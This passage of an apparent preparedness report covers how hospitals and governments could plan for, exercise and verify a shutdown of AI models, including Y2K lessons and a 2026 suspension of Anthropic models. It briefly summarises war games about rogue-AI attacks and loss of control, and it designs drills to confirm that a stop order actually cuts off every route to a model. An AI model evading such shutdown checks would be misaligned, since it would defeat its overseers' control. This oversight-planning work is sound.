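Error rates need an independent check. At the imaginary hospital, a senior nurse could rank a sample of the same patients again without seeing the staff's rankings. Comparing the staff's rankings with the AI's would only show how often the two agree, because the AI also makes mistakes.

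If a manager picks a quiet Sunday for the AI-free day, staff will seem better at working without AI than they usually are. The Polish trial avoided this problem by using the date to determine when the AI was on, and a hospital could draw its AI-free days at random. The hospital also has to compare similar work with and without AI. *Toward Measuring AI's Effects on Skill Formation* (2026) reports that students scored much higher on assignments with AI than in supervised exams without it, but the assignments and exams also differed in format, timing and stakes, so the gap could not be attributed to AI. A hospital would have the same problem if it compared real patients on AI days with invented patients in an AI-free exercise.

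One day is enough to show a large fall in output, but usually not a change in the error rate. To have an 80% chance of detecting a fall like the one in Poland, from 28.4% to 22.4%, a hospital would need about 820 examinations in each group. Few hospitals do that many in a day, so they would have to combine results from many AI-free days or from several hospitals. Records from before the AI arrived also provide a baseline, so a hospital about to introduce AI should start recording output and errors now.

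The planner can use these figures to work out how much each shift could do in a halt by multiplying the output per worker by the number of workers who could come in, allowing for sleep and illness. The calculation should also account for work that someone has to redo because of errors. If the result is 100 decisions a day and the hospital needs 300, the planner must list who will make the other 200 or which work will stop.

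## List what depends on AI and prepare substitutes: the year-2000 method

A hospital can assign staff to its fallback procedures only if it knows which tasks would stop when AI is shut down, and this is hard to know because much of its AI is inside products it buys from other companies. A government planning for a whole country has the same problem thousands of times over. The closest precedent is the repair of the year-2000 computer fault, or Y2K. According to the International Y2K Cooperation Center (2000), which helped governments share information under United Nations auspices, officials and companies in over 170 countries worked on it.

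The fault arose because programmers had saved storage space by recording years with two digits. The year 1997 became "97", and a program that read "00" could not tell 2000 from 1900. A program that calculated the age of someone born in 1935 by subtracting 35 from 00 would get minus 35. Some programs would then stop, while others would keep running and pass wrong results to other systems.

### How the repair worked

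The US General Accounting Office (GAO), which audits the federal government for Congress, divided the work into five phases in *Year 2000 Computing Crisis* (1997): awareness, assessment, renovation, validation and implementation. An agency first appointed someone to run the programme and made sure its executives understood the problem. It then listed and ranked its systems, repaired or replaced the important ones, tested the results and put the new versions into use, sometimes running them alongside the old ones for a while.

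People planning for the loss of AI can borrow most from the assessment phase. GAO told agencies to start with the work they did for the public and link each computer system to that work. For every system, they had to record the owner, its hardware and software, and the outside organisations it exchanged data with. They also had to check whether anyone still had the source code, the text programmers write and edit, because nobody could repair a program without it. They had to look outside the computer department too, at telephone switches and building controls. Agencies then decided which systems they must convert, which they should convert and which could wait, based on how much harm a failure would do and how soon it would come.

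Many organisations had never made such a list. *Y2K Aftermath* (2000), a report by the Senate Special Committee on the Year 2000 Technology Problem, found that the US Department of Defense had not known how many critical systems it had. Making the list also took longer than planned. By the end of August 1997, only half of the 24 main federal departments and agencies had finished the assessment, and the other half accounted for about 70% of the expected cost.

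GAO expected testing to take more than a year and perhaps over half of the budget, because agencies had to test each repaired system and its connections to the others. It estimated that formal tests catch 80–90% of software errors, leaving staff to find the rest in daily use.

Since some errors would get through, agencies also needed plans for working without their computers. Several at first intended to write such plans only if their repairs fell behind schedule, according to GAO's *Year 2000 Computing Challenge* (1999). In its guide to contingency planning, *Year 2000 Computing Crisis* (1998), GAO told them to assume the loss of all critical information systems. Even an agency that finished its repairs on time could lose a repaired system to an unexpected error, or lose its electricity because the power company had not finished its own.

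For each main task, the agency had to set the lowest acceptable output and a recovery time objective, meaning how soon the task had to be running again. It then chose a substitute, which could be another automated system, a basic version built from off-the-shelf software, or people working by hand. GAO considered manual work undesirable because it normally meant hiring and training more staff. The agency also had to set a date for activating each plan by counting back from the end of 1999. If a substitute took eight months to set up, work on it had to begin by 30 April. Teams then rehearsed the plans.

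### The drills and the night itself

The North American Electric Reliability Council (NERC), an industry body, organised two drills for electricity companies in 1999. In the first, on 9 April, operators practised gathering and relaying data after losing part of their normal communications. About 200 major utilities in the United States and Canada took part, according to AEP (1999), one of the companies involved.

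NERC called the drill a success but also found many faults, which *Testing backup communication systems between operators* (Donelan, 1999) relayed to a mailing list for internet engineers. Some emergency phone numbers were wrong, and some staff had little training on newly installed backup equipment. The backup channels became congested, which showed that operators had to agree whose messages went first. A "small number" of the backup systems did not work at all. An inventory that recorded only whether each company had a backup would have missed these faults.

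The second drill ran from 10 p.m. on 8 September to 2 a.m. on 9 September and rehearsed the staffing planned for New Year's Eve. Kentucky Living's *Passing The Y2k Test* (1999) reports that 15,000 employees of 400–500 utilities took part, at more than 1,000 substations and power plants. NERC picked the date because some old programs used 9999 as a code for "stop", so 9/9/99 might have caused trouble. NERC's summary was "No problems reported", although one Kentucky utility found a noisy radio that needed repair. There may have been fewer faults in September because companies had fixed what they found in April. But both sets of results came from the organiser and the participants, and neither drill interrupted anyone's electricity.

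The drills also left out many small companies. NERC had listed more than 3,000 electricity providers. Public Utilities Fortnightly's *News Digest* reported that NERC published the names of those actively complying with its programme and said it would name the others later.

On the night of the rollover, the US government watched events from an Information Coordination Center with a staff of about 175 to 200. Nextgov's *President's Y2K council disbands* (2000) says the centre worked around the clock from 30 December to 3 January. It presumed each sector, such as power or finance, was working normally and marked it green unless someone reported a problem. Emergency managers in every state were on duty at the same time and in direct contact with the federal emergency agency. The Senate committee says this had never happened before in anticipation of a single hazard.

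Abroad, 159 countries reported their status to the International Y2K Cooperation Center before and after midnight. These reports reassured the public, but they were incomplete. The Senate committee notes that 32 countries, including Britain, Germany and Australia, reported no incidents on the center's website even though reliable news services had found some in those countries. GitLab's staff similarly mistook an absence of warnings for a sign that their backups worked. In an AI halt, a coordination center should ask every hospital and utility to report at fixed hours and treat a missing report as a possible failure.

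### What it cost and what still failed

The US Commerce Department estimated that American government and business spent about $100 billion on year-2000 work, including more than $8 billion by the federal government. The International Y2K Cooperation Center puts private spending worldwide at $200 billion, and other estimates of the world total reach $500 billion. These figures are rough because organisations never agreed on how to count the cost.

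Hundreds of failures still occurred, mostly small and brief. The Senate committee compiled a list from news reports and other sources it considered reliable, but it could not verify each case or prove that the date fault was responsible. A US military satellite intelligence system failed in its ground station shortly after midnight Greenwich time. Seven of the eight servers that the Navajo Nation's police used to dispatch officers failed, and staff worked by hand until 19 January. Hospital dialysis machines failed in Egypt. A bank problem caused a one-day delay in $50 million of payments from Medicare, the US public health insurance program for older people.

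Some of the trouble came from the repairs and tests. A Florida county sent out water bills a month late after changes meant to fix the date fault had filled them with wrong data. A Milwaukee telephone company had to reprint part of its directory because its updated software had added errors. In Charlotte, North Carolina, the emergency-call system broke down during a year-2000 test three days before the date change.

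### Did the world spend too much?

Because so little went wrong, critics argued that much of the money had been wasted. They pointed out that countries had spent very different amounts and fared about equally well. The International Y2K Cooperation Center's index of spending in 50 countries, adjusted for how many automated systems each had, ranged from $2 in Bulgaria to $318 in Sweden.

The usual reply is that the countries that spent little had less to repair, as John Koskinen, who led the American effort, said in an interview with the US government's Office of International Information Programs (2000). This can't explain the whole gap, because the index already allows for the number of systems. American systems were also more complex and more closely connected than those in most countries, which made each one harder to fix, but that alone seems unlikely to explain a difference of about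 160 times.

Those who started their year-2000 repairs late used work that others had paid for. In 1996, repairing mainframe software was estimated to cost $1 to $2 per line of code, and experts expected the price to exceed $4 by 1998 as programmers became scarce. Instead, it fell to a few cents because programmers had built tools that found and fixed the dates automatically. Late starters also didn't have to retest every kind of lift and power-plant controller, because others had already published which ones were safe. If the early starters had waited too, there would have been fewer tools and test results to share. Some countries also saved money by turning their computers' clocks back, which only postponed the problem.

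Foreign failures may also have gone unreported. Senator Robert Bennett, who chaired the Senate committee, said people had kept some of them from the press out of embarrassment, according to Deseret News' *Bennett disbands panel on Y2K bug*.

The critics' case is strongest for embedded chips, the small processors inside equipment such as pumps and lifts. In late 1998 and early 1999, experts projected that 2–3% of these chips would fail. By the last quarter of 1999, tests suggested a failure rate of 0.001%, at least 2,000 times lower. People could learn this only by testing, so the first tests were worth doing, but much of the later work on this equipment was probably unnecessary.

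The best evidence of what would have happened without repairs comes from firms that made none. Some shops that had not installed a free upgrade to their payment software charged customers twice, and a small trucking firm lost access to its accounts for the same reason. The fault in financial software was real, but its effects on these firms were minor and the firms could fix them afterwards. There is no such comparison for power grids or hospitals. The Senate committee and the cooperation center both judged the effort worthwhile, but both had helped to lead it. On this evidence, repairing payment and benefit systems was worth the money, but nobody can say how much of the other spending was.

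The year-2000 work also had lasting benefits. Many organisations got their first complete inventory of their systems, documented old programs and got rid of systems they didn't need. Some of the spending brought forward purchases that companies would have made anyway. An AI inventory could be similarly useful even if no halt comes, because a hospital that knows where it uses AI can also cope better when a single provider fails.

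### An inventory of AI dependence

To adapt the method, a government would start by ranking essential services by how soon their loss would endanger life or public order. It would need help from each industry. In the 1990s, the US government set up more than 20 working groups, each led by a federal agency and including the industry's trade associations. Congress also passed a law in 1998 that limited companies' liability for what they disclosed in good faith about their readiness. Companies would probably want similar protection before admitting that they can't run a water plant without an AI supplier. The completed list would also help an attacker, so the government would have to restrict access to it.

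Each service then has to trace the AI inside the products it buys. Darren Guccione of the security company Keeper Security told ITPro that organisations should find out which of their most important tasks use AI, who supplies the models, and which databases and software are linked to them. The hospital should ask each supplier whether its product works without its AI, which model the product uses, and who runs it. Since most US hospitals get their predictive models from the company that supplies their electronic records, one clear answer from that company would help many of them. Suppliers should ask their own suppliers the same questions, because the wholesaler may not know what AI its telephone company uses.

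The inventory should also include AI that a shutdown order does not name. According to Mondaq, the US order of June 2026 barred only foreign nationals from using Anthropic's two models. Anthropic could not tell foreign users from American ones, so it switched the models off for everyone, and customers in Britain lost access without warning. Contracts offer little protection, since most let the provider suspend a service without compensation if it becomes unlawful.

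Suppliers' answers may be wrong. Most software companies in the 1990s did not reveal their source code, so GAO advised agencies to also check warranties and run their own tests. The hospital could block a spare copy of a product from reaching its AI model and see what stops working. Planned outages of the real system can uncover dependencies that nobody thought to list.

For every task on the list, managers then name a fallback, the lowest acceptable output and a maximum tolerable outage, which is the longest the task can stop before the harm becomes unacceptable. Mondaq gives the example of an accountancy firm whose AI agent signs up new clients. The firm might tolerate losing the agent for a few days, but losing it for weeks or months could be disastrous. The recovery time in GAO's guide is a target for getting the task running again, so it must be shorter than the maximum tolerable outage.

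Mondaq and ITPro also pass on advice to line up a second AI provider, and Mondaq suggests using older models that are less likely to be ordered shut down. Neither is enough for an AI halt, which would stop the second provider too, along with any older models that weren't exempt. Every essential task therefore needs at least one fallback that uses no AI.

At the imaginary hospital, the maximum tolerable outage for drug ordering depends on stock and delivery times. Suppose the pharmacy holds eight days' supply of insulin and the wholesaler delivers two days after an order. Ordering could stop for six days before insulin ran out. But the pharmacy holds only two days' supply of one antibiotic, which takes a day to arrive, so ordering that drug can stop for only one day. In a halt, the wholesaler would be working without AI as well. If its deliveries took twice as long, the antibiotic would run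 out unless the pharmacist ordered it immediately. By raising its stock of the antibiotic to four days, the hospital would gain a margin of two days even with slow deliveries. The entry might then look like this:

| Task | AI it depends on | Fallback without AI | Lowest acceptable output | Maximum tolerable outage | Recovery target |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Drug ordering (top rank) | The hospital's ordering agent and the wholesaler's telephone line | A pharmacist counts stock and calls a named person at the wholesaler on a direct number | Orders for the 60 drugs that patients can't safely go without | Two days, set by the antibiotic | One day |

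The hospital could not have filled in this row alone, because the direct number and the delivery times have to come from the wholesaler. If the wholesaler can't say how fast it would deliver without AI, the two days are a guess, and the hospital should hold more stock.

### Where the comparison fails

Everyone knew when the year-2000 work had to be finished, so managers could bring in extra staff for one weekend. The Senate committee thinks that standby staff and a switch to manual operation may have prevented many failures. An AI halt could come on any day, possibly without notice, so hospitals could not keep extra staff waiting for it. Planners also cannot count back from a deadline, as GAO did. If a task can stop for only two days and its fallback takes eight months to set up, the hospital has to set up the fallback and train people before a halt happens.

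Without a deadline, managers can keep putting the work off. A regulator could set deadlines, for instance by requiring a hospital to finish its inventory before renewing its contract with an AI supplier.

AI also spreads while people are making the list. In the 1990s, information about companies' readiness was often out of date by the time anyone published it, but the number of unrepaired systems was falling. The number of tasks that depend on AI is probably rising, and a supplier can add a model to a product in a routine update. The hospital should date each entry, require suppliers to report when they add AI, and recheck the most important entries after every major update.

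Finally, a fallback for AI needs continuing upkeep, whereas a year-2000 repair was made once. A corrected date program did the same job as before, and the US government closed its year-2000 office within months. The hospital's ordering agent has no fault to correct. The hospital uses it because it saves work, and as long as it uses the agent, someone has to keep the phone numbers current, the stock high enough and the staff in practice. Automatic tools made fixing old code much cheaper, but most of the cost of a fallback for AI is staff time, which sharing software between hospitals would do little to reduce.

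## Choose between a discussion, a simulation and a live test

Once the imaginary hospital has listed a fallback for each task, it has to find out whether the fallbacks work. Managers can talk them through, rehearse them while the AI keeps running, or switch the AI off and use them.

### Four forms of exercise

In a tabletop exercise, people only talk. In a simulated exercise, staff carry out the fallback procedures in real time, but the AI stays on and real patients are not affected. The pharmacist might count the insulin and phone an order to a colleague who plays the wholesaler. In a partial live test, the hospital switches off one AI system and staff do the real work without it. In a full live test, it switches off all its AI at once, ideally while its main suppliers do the same.

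American emergency planners sort exercises differently, into the seven types of the Homeland Security Exercise and Evaluation Program (HSEEP). Four are discussions, according to *Exercise Descriptions*, a guide from the US federal emergency agency, FEMA. A seminar introduces people to a plan, a workshop produces one, a tabletop applies it to an imagined emergency, and a game often sets teams against each other. The other three types require people to act. A drill usually tests one function in a single organisation. In a functional exercise, managers respond to events in real time, usually without moving staff or equipment. In a full-scale exercise, several organisations may send out people and equipment as if the emergency were real.

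The tabletop form used here covers all four of HSEEP's discussion-based exercise types, and a simulated exercise is roughly a functional exercise. Live tests have no exact counterpart because no HSEEP type requires anyone to switch off a working service. A partial live test is closest to a drill and a full live test to a full-scale exercise, each with a real outage added. If a city reports that it has held a full-scale exercise, a planner should ask whether it switched off any working services.

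| Form | What it can reveal | What it cannot reveal | Preparation and people | Possible harm |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Tabletop | Gaps and contradictions in the plan, unclear authority | Whether equipment works, how fast staff are | Three to five months, or a few weeks for a simple one; about 10 to 30 people | Lost staff time, false confidence |
| Simulated | Speed, errors, steps where staff wait for each other | Hidden links between systems, since all of them stay on | Over four months for 600 people at Johns Hopkins | Staff missing from normal work, an exercise message that someone takes for real |
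| Partial live | Whether one fallback can carry real work, what else stops with the AI | Effects of several systems or suppliers losing AI together | Perhaps two months and one department | Delays or mistakes in one service |
| Full live | Faults that appear only when everything is off, the size of the backlog | Effects of a longer or wider halt than the test | Perhaps a year, the whole hospital and its suppliers | Injury or death, failures that spread to other services |

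The planning times for tabletops come from *Simulation exercises in public health settings* (Moulsdale, Turner and colleagues, 2021), a guide for the European Union's disease-control agency. The guide allows one day for the event and another four to six weeks to evaluate it. One of its examples, on an outbreak of a mosquito-borne virus, had 26 participants. The figures for live tests are rough guesses for the imaginary hospital, because there is too little experience of switching off AI to know what is typical. WHO describes full-scale exercises as typically large events that last several days and involve many agencies.

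### Why the order matters

A fault in the plan is easiest to fix before anyone depends on it. Suppose the plan has one coordinator both assigning beds and answering the wholesaler's calls. Managers who talk it through will probably notice the problem, and they can change the plan in a few minutes. In a live test, patients would wait for beds while managers fixed it. However, Moulsdale and colleagues advise against using the tabletop discussion to write the plan. A workshop can draft it first, and the tabletop can then test it.

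A simulated exercise then measures whether staff are fast and accurate enough for a live test. Suppose ten patients an hour arrive at night, and the two newer nurses on duty can each rank four an hour correctly. Two patients an hour would go unranked, which adds up to 12 after six hours. The hospital can discover this with copies of old patient records and train the nurses before real patients depend on their rankings.

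A partial live test should come before a full one because staff can trace any trouble to the system they switched off. If everything is off and the pharmacy's labels stop printing, the cause could be any of a dozen models. Staff also learn whether the system restarts properly, and a failed restart is manageable with one system but dangerous with all of them.

*Training and Exercise Planning Workshop (TEPW) User Guide* recommends a schedule of increasingly complex exercises, covering three to five years if possible. That is too slow for checks that can't hurt anyone. Staff can log in to the old scheduling program or call the numbers on the phone list this week. A long schedule also makes it easy to repeat the tabletop exercise every year and keep postponing the live test.

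### What the AI exercises have covered

None of the AI exercises on the public record is known to have touched a working system.

RAND has published the most detail, on its four runs of Robot Insurgency over two months from spring 2025. There were 50 players in total, with 11 to 14 in each run. Seventeen were current or former government officials and the rest were analysts. They played the senior officials who advise the US President in a security crisis. Each run lasted two hours, and players did not need to prepare. The scenario opened with news that a cyberattack on self-driving vehicles, drones, robots and the controls of water and power systems had killed 26 people in Los Angeles.

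Their advice depended on whom they blamed. If China was responsible, they wanted a response forceful enough to discourage it from moving against Taiwan. If a rogue AI was responsible, they needed China's help to lock down networks. Doing both would have been very hard, so they looked for steps that made sense either way, such as isolating data centres that the attacker might have compromised. Officials might have to decide on an AI halt with the same uncertainty about who is responsible, so a rehearsal should include that uncertainty.

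In all four runs, players doubted that the United States could shut down computer-controlled machines on a wide scale. They did not know which ones were most vulnerable or whether companies could coordinate to turn them off. Some suggested building physical switches into the machines. When deciding what infrastructure to unplug, they fell back on the government's general list of critical sectors. They also wanted to know how their emergency measures would affect the economy, and asked for backup systems for finance, food and health care.

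In every run, at least some players argued that the country would need AI to defend itself against AI-enabled attacks. An AI halt could remove that defence along with the attacker. A future game could make players choose which defensive systems to exempt, then respond if one of them is compromised.

The players' doubts about a shutdown are informed opinions, since nobody tried to shut anything down. Nor did the players have to manage a country through several days of a shutdown. The scenario may have made them more pessimistic, because it assumed that the rogue agents had already spread around the world. RAND made small changes to the scenario between runs, and its analysts judged which issues had mattered most.

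The other exercises left less evidence. The US cyber agency's tabletop in June 2024 is now mainly of historical interest. According to the agency's press release, participants included OpenAI, Microsoft, Nvidia, the FBI and the National Security Agency, and the exercise was meant to help the agency write a guide to handling AI security incidents. The agency did not disclose the simulated incident at the time, so outsiders had little basis for judging how demanding the exercise was. Axios' *Microsoft, OpenAI, Nvidia join feds for first AI attack simulation* (2024) describes this nondisclosure as standard practice.

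In January 2025, the Center for AI Policy, an advocacy group, brought together public safety officials, federal agencies and AI experts to discuss how AI could disrupt emergency services. Its *Building Resilience to AI's Disruptions to Emergency Response* (2025) gives the example of a flood of fake calls, in which a fire crew has to decide whether to send a full response to a tenth report of a burning building after nine in a row were false. The article warns that emergency services are not ready, but it gives few details of what the participants concluded.

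The Institute for Security and Technology, a think tank, ran a simulation on 8 April 2025 at a symposium in Washington. Players represented the CIA, the State Department, China and others, and had to respond to ambiguous intelligence that a leading AI laboratory might have lost control of a system. The institute's *Responding to the Unknown* (2025) quotes one participant, Peter Huang, as saying "There is nothing in place—no plan, no manual". He also thought it seemed impossible to write a plan that covered every threat. The institute's summary leaves out how many people took part and what they decided.

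AI companies hold exercises of their own but disclose very little about them. *AI companies plot "day after" scenarios for public revolt* (Curi, 2026) reports that executives at Anthropic, OpenAI and other companies are privately working through what would follow a catastrophic AI event. They think the most likely such event is a cyberattack that cuts off financial services, the internet or even power and water. OpenAI confirmed that it runs such exercises but said it does not treat the scenarios as inevitable. Anthropic declined to comment.

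Most of this planning concerns politics. The planners expect Democrats to gain power in the midterm elections and to move quickly to shut down AI after such an event, and Curi says the companies are focusing on educating members of Congress. That may help lawmakers write a better law, but it would not help a hospital cope with a shutdown. The companies may also privately rehearse switching off their models.

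In all these exercises, AI caused the emergency, through an attack, a loss of control or a flood of fake calls, and no participant had to run a service without AI.

### Whether exercises improve later performance

There is little evidence that rehearsing an emergency helps people handle a real one better, although planners usually assume it does. This is true even in public health, where exercises are common. *Enhancing the design, conduct and evaluation of public health emergency preparedness exercises* (Chambers, Khan and colleagues, 2025) screened 439 studies and found 15 that offered lessons on running exercises well. Ten of these evaluated a single exercise. Most relied on participants' feedback or the organisers' own reflections, and only six gave enough information to meet more than half of the items on a quality checklist.

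The review was not designed to assess whether exercises work, and it left out studies that reported only an exercise's results. But Chambers and colleagues say that research on how exercises affect performance in real emergencies is underdeveloped. It consists mainly of a few studies of health care and first responders.

Studies more often measure how participants feel and what they know. *Major challenges and barriers for successful management of health exercises* cites one that found gains in teamwork, knowledge and self-confidence, and another that also had observers score participants' skills with a checklist. A gain in confidence can be misleading, because the hospital's managers might feel better prepared after a successful tabletop exercise even though half the numbers on their phone list are still wrong.

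Large emergencies are too rare for researchers to compare many organisations that exercised with many that did not. *A Conceptual Framework to Measure Systems' Performance during Emergency Preparedness Exercises* notes that the United States had spent well over $20 billion on health security since 2002, yet had little systematic data on which programmes worked best. According to *Using exercises to improve public health preparedness*, some countries that had exercised together said this improved their response to the 2009 influenza pandemic. But they were judging their own performance, and countries that organise joint exercises may be better prepared anyway. Participants in the exercises studied in that paper rated them lowest for identifying key gaps.

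The case for live tests depends less on this research. If a test shows that a software licence has expired, the hospital can renew it, whether or not anyone's skills have improved. Similarly, the electricity companies' drill in April 1999 exposed wrong phone numbers and backup systems that did not work. A tabletop exercise can also correct a plan, but much of its other benefit is supposed to come from changes in the participants, and the evidence that those changes last is weak.

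The hospital could gather better evidence itself by drawing lots to choose ten of its 20 triage nurses for practice with the printed scale, then comparing the two groups on the next AI-free day. A senior nurse who doesn't know which nurses practised would check the rankings. With 20 nurses, the hospital could detect only a large difference, so several hospitals should pool their results.

### A sequence for the hospital

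The hospital can start with a two-hour tabletop discussion for about 12 people, including representatives of the wholesaler and the company that supplies its electronic records. A facilitator opens by announcing that every AI provider has cut off its models. Half an hour later, the players learn that the wholesaler's telephone line is dead, and then that the halt will last at least a week. They should leave with a list of decisions that nobody had made, such as who may cancel planned operations.

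Next, staff carry out the corrected plan for a full day and night while the AI stays on. Nurses rank copies of recent patient records, the pharmacist counts real stock, and the coordinator builds the next day's schedule on the spreadsheet. The hospital needs a pass mark before it puts patients at risk. It might require each shift to rank patients at least as fast as they normally arrive, with no more serious errors than before the AI was introduced. Moulsdale and colleagues discourage pass-or-fail goals because they want participants to improve step by step, but that advice suits a discussion.

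The live tests should begin with the task where a mistake is easiest to correct. If the hospital switches off the AI that orders drugs one morning, after checking that it has enough of every essential drug, the pharmacist can correct a missed order the same afternoon. Scheduling comes next, since a double-booked bed causes delay and is sometimes dangerous. Triage comes last because a wrongly ranked patient could die within the hour.

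For the first live triage test, the hospital could leave the model running on a screen that only a senior nurse can see. She would step in if the model flagged a patient as urgent whom the nurses had ranked low. But anything else that depends on the model would keep working, so the hospital wouldn't find those dependencies. Once the nurses have passed this test, the hospital should repeat it with the model completely off.

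A full live test would also show how the tasks compete for the same staff and what happens when suppliers lose their AI too. The hospital could learn much of this with less risk by switching off the AI for scheduling and drug ordering together while triage stays on, and asking the wholesaler to switch off its telephone AI on the same day. If those tests still reveal new faults, the hospital is not ready for a full live test.

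## Test that the stop order works

When the imaginary hospital switches off its own AI for a live test, its managers choose the moment and can see the result. In an AI halt, officials would send an order to the companies that run the models, and the hospital might first hear of it when the triage rankings disappeared. The government therefore needs its own rehearsal to find out how long an order takes to reach every provider and whether the models stop.

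### Six links from the decision to an outside check

A stop order passes through six links, and a drill should time each one separately. If officials know only that a model stopped after five hours, they can't tell whether the engineers were slow or the order sat unread in a mailbox.

| Link | What happens | What to measure | What a failure looks like |
|---|---|---|---|
| Issue | Officials decide, then sign and send the order | Minutes from the decision to sending | Two agencies wait for each other to sign, or engineers can't tell which models the order covers |
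| Receipt | Someone at the provider with the authority to act reads the order | Minutes from sending to reading, by day and at night | The order goes to a mailbox that nobody watches at weekends |
| Authentication | The provider checks that the order is genuine | Minutes to accept a real order, and the share of forged orders that staff reject | Staff obey a forgery, or doubt a real order for hours |
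| Execution | The provider cuts off the models | Minutes until the last customer request gets an answer | One route stays open, such as access through a reseller |
| Confirmation | The provider reports the result to the government | Minutes from cut-off to report, and whether the report is true | The provider reports that it sent the command, without checking the models |
| Outside check | Independent testers try to use the models | Minutes until they have tried every known route, and how many still work | A model answers after the provider has reported that it is off |

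Officials can test the wording of a stop order without shutting anything down by giving the same draft to engineers at several providers and asking each to list the systems they would switch off. If the lists differ, officials should rewrite the order before anyone needs it.

In a drill, the night staff should receive a real stop order and a forged one without knowing which is which. If staff accept forged orders, a criminal could switch off a country's hospital software with a convincing email. The provider should confirm each order by calling a number from its own records, never one printed in the order. The order that ends a halt needs the same check, since a forged one could restart a dangerous system.

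### A sample drill log

The times below are invented. In this drill, a ministry orders the provider of the hospital's triage model to switch off a spare copy that no real patient depends on. Outside testers hold 40 accounts on the spare copy, some bought through a reseller.

| Time (invented) | Event | Result |
|---|---|---|
| 02:00 | The duty official decides to issue the order | Clock starts |
| 02:12 | The ministry sends the signed order | Issue: 12 minutes |
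| 02:31 | The provider's night engineer reads it | Receipt: 19 minutes |
| 02:46 | The engineer calls the ministry back and matches a code | Authentication: 15 minutes |
| 03:20 | The provider's own website and app stop answering | Execution: 34 minutes, by the provider's count |
| 03:25 | The provider reports that the model is off | Confirmation: 5 minutes |
| 03:41 | Testers still get answers through the reseller | Outside check: failed |
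| 04:05 | The reseller cuts off its customers | Execution: 79 minutes, corrected |
| 04:20 | Testers try all 40 accounts again and get no answers | Outside check: passed |

The model kept answering for 125 minutes after the official's decision, although by the provider's count it stopped after 80. For 16 of those 125 minutes, the ministry believed an incorrect report. The log shows that signing the order faster could save at most 12 minutes, while a complete list of resellers could save 45.

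In a drill with many providers, the halt is complete only when the slowest one stops. If nine companies stop within an hour and the tenth takes half a day, the halt takes half a day, and an average would hide that.

### The order of 12 June 2026

The closest thing to a live test of these links happened by accident, through politics. On 9 June 2026, Anthropic released two versions of one model. Fable 5 had strong safeguards and was for the general public, while Mythos 5 had fewer and went to a small group of partners who defend computer systems. Researchers at Amazon, a major investor in Anthropic, found a way around some of Fable 5's safeguards. Amazon's chief executive told the White House on Thursday 11 June, and both models were off by Friday night.

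An Anthropic source quoted in Axios' *How Amazon and the White House ended Anthropic's Fable* (2026) said the government called at 1 p.m. Eastern Time on Friday and gave the company 90 minutes to take both models down, citing a national security threat without giving details. But an official said the administration had already spent hours trying to get the company to withdraw the model.

Officials and Anthropic also disagree about how long it took to reach Dario Amodei, the company's chief executive. In *Inside the whirlwind 24 hours* (Cai and Haslett, 2026), a person close to the company said that officials first asked for him around noon, that he was on the phone within 75 minutes, and that the company offered other senior leaders in the meantime. Officials said they had heard he was at a wellness retreat, which an Anthropic spokesperson called "absolutely false". A drill with a shared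 log would make such disputes less likely. The drill should also check that the provider always has someone on duty who is authorized to switch off a model without asking the chief executive.

The formal order arrived at 5:21 p.m., according to Anthropic's *Statement on the US government directive to suspend access to Fable 5* (2026). The 90-minute deadline reported in headlines such as Daily Sabah's *Trump admin reportedly gave Anthropic 90 minutes to pull AI models* ran from the telephone call and had expired almost three hours before the order arrived. The order took effect immediately, according to Anthropic's *Redeploying Fable 5* (2026), so the company formally had no time to comply. Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick threatened criminal and civil penalties for breaking it.

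According to the law firm Mayer Brown's *Commerce Department Extends Export Controls to Advanced AI Models* (2026), Anthropic needed a licence before it gave either model to any foreign person anywhere, including its own foreign employees. American export rules also treat access by a foreigner inside the United States as an export. Lutnick had not ordered a shutdown, but Anthropic couldn't check its users' nationality in real time, so the licence rule led it to shut off access for everyone. The company's engineers could have told officials this beforehand.

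The government issued the order quickly partly because few people had to agree to it. Jeffrey Kessler, the Commerce Department official responsible for export controls, told Congress that such letters don't need formal approval from the State, Defense and Energy departments (S&P Global, 2026). But haste can weaken an order. In *The week that changed AI* (Herrera and Nolan, 2026), Charlie Bullock, a lawyer at the research group LawAI, said the letter was "on very shaky legal ground". Anthropic complied while objecting in public, but in an AI halt some companies might go to court first, so lawyers should review a draft of the order well before it is needed.

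### How long the cut-off took

The best evidence of when Fable 5 stopped comes from a customer. Willison (2026) reports in *Statement on the US government directive to suspend access to Fable 5*, a blog post with the same title as Anthropic's announcement, that the model still worked at 9:01 p.m. He then ran a small program that sent it a greeting about once a minute. The model replied at 9:57 p.m., and the program received an error message at 9:59 p.m.

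That was 4 hours and 38 minutes after the letter arrived. The switch-off itself may have taken far less time, because those hours probably also included reading the letter and deciding how to comply. Cyber Security News' *U.S. Commerce Dept Imposes Export Controls on Anthropic’s Claude Mythos 5* reports that Anthropic "immediately" disabled access, a vague claim that a timed outside check can correct.

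Willison's check cost almost nothing, and a government could repeat it on a larger scale. It proves little on its own because it covered only one customer's account and one of the two models. Anthropic also sold Fable 5 through the cloud services of Amazon, Google and Microsoft, so testers would need accounts on each.

Greenberg Traurig's *AI Company Anthropic Suspends Access to Claude Fable 5, Claude Mythos 5*, another law firm's note, recommends that customers look for internal tools that call the model indirectly, alternative names that still lead to it, and suppliers that might keep sending requests to it. It also recommends recording when their access ended and which substitute they used. In an AI halt, the government could collect these records and compare them with the providers' reports.

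Customers cannot test whether a model has stopped running inside the company that made it. Under the June order, Anthropic could lawfully have kept both models running for its American staff, and Willison's program would have received the same error message. To check compliance with an order to stop the models completely, an inspector would have to go into the data centre, or at least see its records.

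### Why nobody had to work without AI

The error message that Willison received recommended another Anthropic model, Opus 4.8. Anthropic's other models kept working, and so did its competitors'. Customers had had Fable 5 for only three days, too short for many of them to build their work around it. Switching still took some effort because of the checks Greenberg Traurig advised companies to make on whether contracts, data rules and their own testing requirements allowed the substitute.

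The loss was more serious for users of Mythos 5, which Anthropic says is better than any other model at finding and exploiting software vulnerabilities. Axios' *Commerce Department greenlights limited return of Anthropic's Mythos* (2026) reports that the model's removal weakened the cyber capabilities of American allies. The allies' defenders could still use less capable models.

News reports differ on how long the suspension lasted. *Anthropic’s AI models are back online after a two-week government standoff* (Bove, 2026) gives two weeks, *Trump administration lifts restrictions on Anthropic's Fable 5* (Axios, 2026) gives 18 days, and *US lifts restrictions on Anthropic's advanced AI models* (Sobhan, 2026) gives about three weeks. The 18-day figure matches the dates. The government withdrew the controls on the evening of 30 June, and Fable 5 was back by the middle of 1 July, a little over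 18 days after Willison lost access. Two weeks is right only for the American organisations that the government allowed to use Mythos 5 again from 26 June.

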